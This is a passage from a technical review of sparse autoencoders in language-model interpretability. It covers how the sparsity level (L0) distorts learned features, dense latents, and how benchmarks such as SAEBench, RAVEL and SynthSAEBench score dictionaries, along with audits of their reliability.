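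The designs are even harder to tell apart by how readable their latents are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people rate 405 latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders without knowing which design each came from, and the ratings were similar for all three.

McDougall and colleagues describe JumpReLU as only slightly better than the alternatives, so practical considerations may matter more when choosing a method. BatchTopK lets researchers set L0 directly, while JumpReLU lets them change the penalty, as McDougall's team did. The team is less excited about research into new designs than about using autoencoders to study models.

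Good reconstruction at a low L0 does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could have one latent for every possible direction. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, but nobody would learn anything from it.

### What goes wrong when L0 is too low

Lowering L0 shortens the description and increases the error. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that the choice of L0 also changes what the latents represent. When the code has too few active latents to cover the features that are present, training improves reconstruction by mixing features together.

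In one example, two features have perpendicular directions, d₁ and d₂, and each has a strength of 1 whenever it is present. Only the first feature is present on 40% of tokens, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the remaining 20%. The average number of features present per token is 1.2, but the autoencoder is limited to one latent per token.

If the latents point exactly along d₁ and d₂, tokens with only the first feature have no error. Tokens with both features lose one of them, which gives a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

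Now turn the first latent partly towards the second feature, so that it points along 0.6·d₁ + 0.4·d₂, rescaled to length 1. The squared error is then:

- 0.16/0.52 ≈ 0.308 on tokens with only the first feature
- 0.04/0.52 ≈ 0.077 on tokens with both features

The average error is 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 ≈ 0.154, less than half that of the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the second latent fixed at d₂ here. If it can move too, the error can fall to zero with one latent along d₁ and the other along d₁ + d₂, even though no latent then represents the second feature.

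They also prove a more general result for TopK autoencoders with tied weights and no biases. If some tokens have more than k features, it is always possible to reduce the average error by turning a correct latent slightly towards a feature that the code leaves out. Gradient descent will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

Their first experiment with artificial data used five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Another autoencoder started from the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8, and it mixed some of the correlated feature into the latents for the other four. When the correlation was negative, those latents included a negative amount of that feature, and when there was no correlation,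 they did not mix.

The proof does not fully explain this pattern, since its formula predicts positive mixing for any two features that sometimes occur together. A likely reason is that the proof leaves out the decoder bias, which can absorb a feature's average contribution.

Negative mixing could be especially common in language, where most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a latent for French poetry that contains a negative Harry Potter component. Steering a model with this latent would push it away from Harry Potter as well as towards French poetry. They suspect this partly explains why steering with latents often gives disappointing results.

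A larger experiment had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. When the autoencoder was trained with an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and those for common features were affected most. Its squared error was still lower than that of a dictionary of the true features held to the same L0 (2.73 against 4.88), so choosing between them by reconstruction at a fixed L0 would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary.

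### What goes wrong when L0 is too high

A code with spare latents can also learn the wrong directions, because the true ones no longer give a lower reconstruction error than some others. In the earlier example of two perpendicular features, suppose both latents can be active on every token. Latents along (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) can then reconstruct any positive combination of the features exactly, even though each latent mixes the two. The first feature alone, (1, 0), takes about 1.04 of the first latent and 0.21 of the second.

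In the experiment with 50 features, an L0 of 18 produced some mixed latents but left many correct. An L0 that was too high was also easier to recover from than one that was too low. The autoencoder learned the correct features when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when they started at 2 and raised it to 11. Gradually introducing a sparsity penalty, as McDougall and colleagues did over the first 50,000 steps, also lowers L0 to its final value, which is the safer direction.

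The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the latents were clearest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. They still mixed features somewhat because the dictionary was too narrow.

### How to choose L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their columns will point in more similar directions. They measure this by the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of columns:

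c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i ≠ j

If two columns of length 1 both have a component of 0.3 along the same feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The component can be negative in one column, so c_dec uses absolute values. On the artificial data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing scores across more than 100 tasks peaked at an L0 of around 200, but most of the publicly available autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

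JumpReLU autoencoders were less sensitive to the sparsity setting. On artificial data, a wide range of penalty weights led to an L0 close to the true value. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they did much better than BatchTopK on sparse probing when L0 was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this is because each latent has its own threshold. With a single threshold, an L0 of 750 seemed to be too high for some latents and too low for others. Their experiments used a version of JumpReLU from Anthropic that replaces the count of active latents with a smooth approximation and lets the penalty train the other weights too, so these results may not apply to every JumpReLU autoencoder.

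The evidence that many autoencoders are too sparse is fairly strong on artificial data but weaker on language models, where it comes from a few layers of two small models. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, c_dec was almost flat over a wide range of L0 above 200, so it could rule out very low L0 values but not identify the best one. Real features may also have similar directions, as the three base64 latents described earlier did, and a dictionary that represents them correctly would not have the lowest possible c_dec. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using c_dec alongside sparse probing when labelled data are available.

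Finding the minimum also takes a series of training runs. One alternative is to adjust L0 automatically during training, starting high to avoid the damage done by a low value. This worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

A higher L0 gives the reader more latents to look at on every token. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that more active latents made simple explanations based on token patterns less accurate but helped individual latents match known concepts, until that match also got worse at 512 active latents, not far below the model's 768 dimensions. McDougall and colleagues found that raising L0 improved reconstruction for Gemma 3 1B without much effect on automated interpretability scores. They released autoencoders with target L0 values from 10 to 150, so users can choose between shorter and more complete descriptions. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso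 are right, though, the shortest descriptions may be wrong as well as incomplete.

### Latents that are active all the time

L0 is an average, so it doesn't show how much latents differ in how often they are active. Researchers call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more dense latents in JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders than in Gated ones, though never more than 0.06% of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, that is at most 78. If there were 78, they would contribute more than 7.8 to L0, which is over 15% of the total if L0 is 50.

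Dense latents tend to be hard to interpret, and the sparsity penalty does little to prevent them. In a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. One latent active on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to L0, the same as 500 latents each active on one token in 1,000. If the dense latent reduces the error more than the 500 do, training will favour it. On this view, dense latents are an artefact of how researchers measure sparsity.

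Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many dense latents reflect something real in the subject model. They took the dense latents of an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions these latents covered from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions covered by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Dense latents therefore depend on a particular part of the activations, rather than appearing whatever the autoencoder is trained on.

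Most of the densest latents also came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions. This makes sense if the subject model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs one latent for positive values and another for negative values.

Sun and colleagues identified several things that dense latents respond to:

- the token's position in the sentence, paragraph or text
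- whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, as opposed to a word such as "the"
- the first letter of the next token, which accounted for 20% of dense latents at layer 25
- how uncertain the model is about the next token

To study uncertainty, researchers removed the directions of certain dense latents from the activations and measured how spread out the model's predictions became. Removing one direction had an especially large effect, which shrank when they held fixed the rescaling that the model applies before making its prediction. This suggests that the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence.

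Another group of dense latents seemed to change meaning from text to text. In one text, the two latents of a pair tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another they tracked healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and had a language model judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The judge rated 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53–80% when they came from other texts. The latents may mark whichever topic is active, in which case no single description would fit them.

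Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they found, and they think some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that the dense latents of autoencoders trained from different random seeds together cover the same set of directions, but each autoencoder divides that set into different latents. So dense latents may together capture a real signal even when the way it is divided among them is arbitrary.

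Researchers who want to avoid dense latents can penalise them directly. If pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, Smith and colleagues use

penalty = λ · Σᵢ pᵢ (1 + pᵢ/p₀)

The first part is the usual L0 penalty, and the second grows with the square of the frequency. With p₀ set to 0.1, a latent active on half of all tokens receives a penalty of 3λ instead of 0.5λ. The 500 rare latents from the earlier comparison receive a total penalty of 0.505λ, almost the same as before. The straight-through estimator makes it possible to train with this penalty by providing a gradient for each latent's frequency.

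Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It removed most dense latents and changed the frequencies of the others little. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with ordinary JumpReLU but still compared well with TopK and Gated autoencoders. They also weighted automated interpretability scores by how often each latent is active, so that an unreadable dense latent counts for more than a rare one. By this measure, the latents were about as interpretable as before, or slightly more so.

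In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a strong frequency penalty to their target-L0 penalty and eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. Sun and colleagues object that such penalties suppress real signals as if they were defects. The signals remain in the activations after the dense latents are removed, so the autoencoder has to spread them over less frequent latents or leave them in the reconstruction error. McDougall and colleagues' evaluations do not show which happened.

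## How do researchers judge whether a latent means anything?

To find out what a latent responds to, researchers usually start by reading the texts that activate it.

### Checking one latent by hand

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic. One latent's strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activated more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions, so anyone who read only the top examples would have thought the latent more specific than it is.

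To test how well a latent's activations match its description, researchers described four latents and had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each from 0 (the description was unrelated to the text) to 3 (it matched cleanly). Strong activations consistently matched the descriptions, and weaker ones did so less well. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found a similar pattern without using descriptions. The strongest tenth of a latent's activations were the easiest to tell apart from texts that did not activate it. A weak activation may reflect a loosely related idea, the model's uncertainty, interference from other features or a slightly wrong description.

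Researchers then look for cases that would prove the description wrong. One latent fired when a Python program misspelled a variable as "rihgt". It also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English prose, so it was not detecting typos in general. It fired on division by zero too, so it was not limited to typos in code. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad range of code errors, though probably not all of them.

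Finally, researchers change the latent's value and see whether the output changes as the description predicts. When Templeton and colleagues forced the code-error latent to three times its maximum on a correct program, the model produced an error message. When they forced it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model gave the result the program would have produced without the bug. This is causal evidence, which reading examples can't provide. However, the values were far outside the latent's normal range, so the experiment tells us more about what the direction can do than what it usually does. They also chose latents with simple interpretations, which are not representative of the whole dictionary.

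### Firings and occurrences

A description can fit every text that activates a latent and still mislead, because the latent may not activate on most of the texts that fit the description. Suppose 1,000 texts contain harmful requests, and a latent activates on 95 of them and on 5 other texts. The description "harmful requests" fits 95% of the texts that activate the latent, a measure called precision. Sensitivity, the share of harmful requests that activate the latent, is only 9.5%. A researcher who used this latent to monitor a chatbot for harmful requests would miss most of them.

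Reading the examples that activate a latent shows only its precision. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of texts that contain the concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) generated such texts by showing a language model 15 texts that activated a latent and asking for 10 similar ones. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. This method doesn't use a written description of the latent, so a bad description can't lower the score.

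One test used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the newly generated texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so the quality of the generated texts did not explain the failures. But the test left out nearly 80% of the latents sampled, because they fired too rarely or stopped firing when the texts were shortened. The results may therefore not apply to latents that fire rarely or depend on a long context.

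### Automated interpretability

Nobody can check millions of latents by hand, so researchers have automated parts of the process. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight measures of autoencoder quality into a standard suite. Its automated interpretability test uses a method called detection:

1. Pick 1,000 latents at random, leaving out dead ones, and record their activity on 2 million tokens of text.
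2. For each latent, show a language model texts that activate it, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a description.
3. Give a language model the description and 14 unmarked texts. Four activate the latent, including the two that activate it most strongly, and the other 10 are random.
4. Ask which texts activate the latent. The score is the share of correct answers.

A judge that always answered "none" would be right about 10 times out of 14, or 71% of the time, so a score of 0.84 is less than halfway from that baseline to a perfect score. Using random texts also lets descriptions that are too broad score well. If a latent responds only to red cars, the description "cars" would still do well because few random texts mention cars.

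A high score is evidence that the description helps predict which texts activate the latent, but not that the latent affects the subject model's output. A latent with a low score may still be meaningful. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes one with a detection score of only 0.6. It had no simple description in terms of its inputs, but it made the model produce words about reputation.

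Paulo and colleagues also compared detection with two other methods. In simulation, a language model predicts the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. Across 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

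Later work gives reasons to prefer detection anyway. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for an autoencoder on GPT-2 small. Texts that did not activate the latent usually had more marks than those that did. A rule that counted marks without using the description reached a balanced accuracy of 90.2% on 500 latents, compared with 84.4% for the language models that were given the description. In detection as SAEBench runs it, the judge sees no marks. Chen shows that a high fuzzing score may be weak evidence that a description is good, but not that published comparisons between dictionaries are wrong.

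Detection scores for individual latents are still unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with different random samples of text. Stable differences between latents accounted for only 18% of the variation in scores on one subject model and 7% on another. The average over a whole dictionary was much steadier. The choice of text, sample, describing model and wording together affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did. It is therefore reasonable to compare averages from one pipeline, but much riskier to compare scores from two papers or to pick the "most interpretable" latents.

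### Starting from a known concept

The other main tests start from concepts that people have already labelled and look for latents that match them.

**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. For each concept, such as French text or positive reviews, SAEBench takes 4,000 labelled training texts and averages every latent's activity over each text. It picks the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 other texts, averaged over 35 tasks from five datasets.

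High accuracy with k = 1 shows that one latent carries information about the concept. The latent may still respond to other things, because the classifier's threshold is learned and can exclude weak activations. The test also does not show that the subject model uses this information.

**RAVEL** tests whether latents can change one fact without changing others. It uses prompts about cities and Nobel Prize winners. To make the model treat Paris as a Japanese city, for example, the test does the following:

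1. Encode the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the autoencoder.
2. Learn which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, using 7,000 training examples.
3. Decode the edited latents, put the result back into the subject model and let it complete prompts about Paris.
4. Measure how often the country changes as intended (the cause score) and how often other facts, such as the language, stay the same (the isolation score).

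The final score is the average of the two. RAVEL can support a causal claim about the subject model's answers, because the model runs on the edited activations. The claim applies to a group of latents selected with labelled data, so RAVEL does not show that any one of them stands for "country".

**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** tests whether latents can remove an unwanted concept from a biased classifier. In one task, the training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can tell the professions apart by gender. SCR finds the latents that contribute most to recognising gender, sets them to zero and tests the classifier on data where gender and profession are unrelated:

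SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

The best accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on the profession. If accuracy rises from 60% to 74% and the best accuracy is 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** extends this to several classes, such as five professions. It trains one classifier for each class, finds the latents that matter most to that classifier and sets them to zero:

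TPP = average drop in accuracy for the intended class − average drop for the other classes

If removing the "accountant" latents costs the accountant classifier 15 percentage points and the other classifiers 3 points on average, this class contributes 0.12.

SCR and TPP change activations but never run the subject model on the changed activations, so they don't test whether the model would behave differently. At most, they can show that a concept is separate enough in the dictionary for someone to remove it from a classifier.

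In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled an autoencoder's decoder directions among its latents to show how much these tests differ. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores hardly changed, because they depend only on when latents fire. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and the SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero. A latent can therefore pass the first two tests even if its decoder direction has nothing to do with the concept.

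### How the designs rank

Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Besides the tests above, SAEBench measures reconstruction, feature absorption, and how well latents can be used to suppress the model's knowledge of a subject (unlearning).

The ranking depended on the measure. With fewer than 100 active latents per token, BatchTopK preserved the subject model's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders. Matryoshka autoencoders came next, ahead of only two others, but in the usual range of L0 they did best on five of the eight measures: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. A Matryoshka autoencoder's dictionary is divided into nested parts, from small to large, and each part has to reconstruct the activation on its own.

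The original ReLU design was again the worst at reconstruction, and it also did worse than the others on most tests of separating concepts. But when more than 200 latents were active per token, it had the best results on sparse probing with a single latent.

No level of sparsity was best on every measure. Automated interpretability scores often improved with fewer active latents (lower L0), while RAVEL and TPP scores were best above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise and advise against combining the measures into one score. The results also depended on the subject model. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts poorly.

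### How reliable are the measures?

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited the suite in May 2026. The audit covered automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, the original version of sparse probing and a newer version with 113 datasets.

The first check was whether a measure gives the same score twice. Chanin ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on one Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents. Since the autoencoder never changed, any difference between the scores was noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two autoencoders tested once each must differ by at least

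t · s · √2 ≈ 3.93 s

before one can conclude, at the usual 95% level, that their true scores differ. The factor t is 2.78, which allows for the uncertainty of estimating s from only five runs.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, original, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
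| Sparse probing, original, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

TPP is noisiest when it removes few latents. At its standard setting of 10 latents, the average score was 0.025, and by the same formula the smallest reliable difference is about 0.04, larger than the score itself. RAVEL's final score, the average of its cause and isolation scores, varied by only 0.001 between runs, although each of the two varied by almost 0.02. A run that did better on one must therefore have done worse on the other.

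These thresholds come from a single autoencoder, and the noise was up to about twice as large on some others. They also account only for randomness in the test, not in the autoencoder's training.

### Scores that fall during training

The second check was whether scores improve as an autoencoder trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders for 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. An autoencoder that has barely started training has had little chance to learn useful directions. If its score falls from then on, more training makes the dictionary worse by that measure.

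Most measures rose throughout the run, but SCR and TPP did not. Both fell for all four autoencoders at settings that removed 50 or more latents. At its standard setting of 10 latents, SCR also fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders. The steeper of these two declines was 0.065 per billion tokens, so the total drop over the run was well above the smallest reliable difference for SCR.

A falling score doesn't prove that a measure is broken. Training could improve reconstruction while making some concepts harder to separate, and a good measure of separation would then fall. To rule this out, researchers need to test the measure on autoencoders whose quality is known.

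### Scores and known quality

Chanin therefore trained 35 autoencoders, of five designs and seven sparsity levels, on artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Their quality has two parts: how closely the decoder directions match the true ones, and how accurately the latents fire when the true features are present. Each measure's rank correlation with them was:

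| Measure | Latents used | Correlation with direction match | Correlation with firing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
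| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The combined features are concepts such as "feature A or feature B", which may be closer to how human concepts relate to a model's features. Sparse probing generally gave higher scores to dictionaries with better directions, but it was less useful for telling good dictionaries apart. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99 on single features, even though the average cosine similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

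At TPP's standard setting, its scores were unrelated to how well the autoencoders' directions matched those of the artificial features, and autoencoders with more accurate firing tended to score lower. SCR ranked dictionaries well with 10 latents, but with 500, worse dictionaries scored higher. Even with 10, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation with direction match ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often the artificial features fired or how much their strengths varied, although each test used only five trained autoencoders.

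SCR and TPP failed more than one check, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using them to evaluate autoencoders. The artificial data could not be used to test automated interpretability, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model. Automated interpretability and RAVEL give repeatable scores, but there is no comparable evidence that those scores track the quality of an autoencoder.

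### Can they separate similar autoencoders?

Researchers usually compare small changes to a design, so Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoders, which differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used. Chanin trained each version three times, with different random seeds, and each run received 34 scores. On nine of those scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings and the original sparse probing test with one latent, a different version scored best with each seed. A researcher who trained each version only once could therefore have named any of three winners on those scores.

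If every seed chose one of the four versions at random, all three choices would differ for about 13 of the 34 scores (37.5%), so the number nine is not strong evidence by itself. Better evidence comes from splitting the variation in each score into differences between versions, between seeds and between points in training. Only seven scores had differences between versions that were clearly larger than chance would produce. Three of those measured reconstruction and one was the share of live latents. The other three were RAVEL's final score and the scores for sparse probing on 113 datasets with one and with five latents.

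The 113-dataset version was the most reliable measure of concepts in the audit. Its scores were very repeatable, rose steadily during training and best separated the four more varied autoencoders. Chanin attributes this to averaging over many more datasets, which reduces the influence of any one of them, and to tuning each classifier by cross-validation, which makes the result depend less on arbitrary settings. The audit did not test these two features separately. The correlations on artificial data come from a simpler form of sparse probing, so they support the general approach more than this particular version.

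The audit weakens some of SAEBench's rankings. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five measures, but two of these were SCR and TPP, so the evidence for the design now comes from sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, which the audit did not cover. The audit also weakens Karvonen's finding that a short finetune on predictions made ReLU autoencoders worse at removing spurious correlations, since that result depends on SCR. Large differences between designs are easier to trust, because the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for the four varied autoencoders but only 0.08 for the four similar ones.

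## Do the diagnostics detect real features when the answer is known?

One way to check a diagnostic is to build activations from known directions and see whether the autoencoders that score well have found those directions. Another is to randomise part of the autoencoder, or the whole subject model, and see whether the scores fall.

### Activations with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to be larger and more realistic than earlier artificial datasets, some of which had fewer than ten features. The recipe for its standard version is:

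1. Draw 16,384 random directions of length 1 in a space of 768 dimensions. These are the true features.
2. Give each feature a firing rate. The rates fall from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, on a curve similar to that of word frequencies.
3. For each activation, choose which features are present, with weak correlations so that some tend to appear together.
4. Apply a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each feature has four children, down to three levels below the root. Remove any feature whose parent is absent, and keep at most one feature from each set of siblings.
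5. Give each remaining feature a strength, and make a child stronger when its parent is stronger.
6. Multiply each direction by its strength, add them up, and add a constant offset.

The trees imitate nested concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". An average activation contains 34 features. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap this much in Gemma-2-2B. They recommend autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, because autoencoders for real language models are probably also too narrow to hold every feature.

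The benchmark has two main scores for recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and then

MCC = average of |cos(dᵢ, tᵢ)| over all pairs

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder column and tᵢ is the direction of its partner. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.15.

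F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its column:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is another name for the sensitivity defined earlier. A latent with perfect precision but a recall of 0.2 has an F1 of only 0.33.

### Better reconstruction, worse features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on 200 million artificial activations each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka autoencoders, whose nested parts must each reconstruct the activation, had the best MCC and F1 even though they reconstructed poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had similar MCC, F1 and variance explained. Matching pursuit autoencoders explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1, so choosing a design by its reconstruction error would have meant choosing one of the worst at finding the features.

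A matching pursuit autoencoder replaces the encoder with a simpler version of the round-by-round search described earlier, one that doesn't refit the weights. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared it with other designs while varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the number of dimensions decreased, every other design explained less of the variance, while matching pursuit explained more even though its MCC and F1 fell.

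In the worked example at the start, matching pursuit would pick d₃ and leave no error, even if the features present were d₁ and d₂. More overlap makes these coincidences more common. Lower reconstruction error from a more thorough search is therefore not, by itself, evidence of better features.

Even the Matryoshka design reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision, so no setting came close to perfect. The activations contained the necessary information, since logistic regression probes trained with the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

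The main pattern held when the researchers changed the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the trees. But when strengths varied widely, the old L1 design had the best MCC, and the researchers don't know why.

### Why recovery rates differ so much

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reported much worse recovery on simpler data. Their true features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with no hierarchy or correlations and an average of 20 present in each sample. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with the closest decoder column was above 0.8.

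When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found 3. TopK recovered 99.9%, perhaps because its strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. When firing rates ranged from about 6% down to 0.0003%, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%.

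These percentages can't be compared with MCC. If every latent had a similarity of 0.75 to its partner, the dictionary would have an MCC of 0.75 but would recover 0% of the features at a threshold of 0.8.

The 100-dimensional space is also far more crowded. If all strengths are 1, a present feature has a dot product of about 1 with the activation, plus or minus some interference. An absent feature has only the interference, whose typical size is √(k/d) for k random directions in d dimensions. This is 0.45 in the data from Korznikov and colleagues and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. If the interference is roughly normal, about 40 absent features score above 1 on a typical activation in the 100-dimensional data, twice the number present. In SynthSAEBench, only about one activation in 60 has any absent feature scoring above 1. But crowding can't fully explain the failures, since TopK succeeded on the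 same data when the features were equally common.

Korznikov and colleagues also made some features fire much more often than others. The most common 7% of features account for about half of all firings, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. The autoencoders recovered mostly common features, as expected when training minimizes squared error. A recovery rate of 7–9% therefore understates how much of a typical activation the dictionary covers, but it is the right figure for anyone looking for rare features.

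When Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench itself, TopK did best, scoring 0.644 at an L0 of 20, and Matryoshka did worst, scoring 0.309 at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first, though they did not test plain TopK. The two groups used different training settings and recovery scores, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso modified the auxiliary loss to revive more of Matryoshka's dead latents. It is unclear which of these differences reversed the ranking, so Matryoshka's advantage may depend on details of training.

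Other artificial tests help locate the failure. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaced a trained encoder with a slower search over the same dictionary. Recovery did not meaningfully improve, so the main problem was that the dictionary's columns were wrong. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), autoencoders recovered some true multidimensional features, but only as groups of latents. No single latent lined up with the feature, so a score based on individual columns would count these features as missed.

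### Does artificial data resemble a real model?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. They built it so that every feature is a direction, and a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model, where some features may not be directions. They also point out that the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in real models. For example, Matryoshka scores well on concepts despite reconstructing poorly, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform almost equally. Researchers already knew these patterns, so reproducing them supports the benchmark less than correctly predicting a new result would.

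Nobody knows how many features a real model has, how often they fire or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and add that real networks may have structure that nobody has thought to include in artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. That isn't certain, because the amount of overlap in their data may make recovery harder than it is in a real model. Their results also show the limits of artificial data, since TopK's large advantage there did not carry over to real activations.

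### Autoencoders with random parts

For their tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines, each of which restricts part of the autoencoder and trains the rest as usual:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder columns stay at their random starting directions. Training can still change the encoder, the biases and any thresholds.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each column can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. Training can change everything else freely.
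- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder rows stay random. Training can change the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fire.

They trained these baselines and ordinary autoencoders on 500 million tokens, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents. According to the paper's summary, the baselines matched the ordinary autoencoders on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

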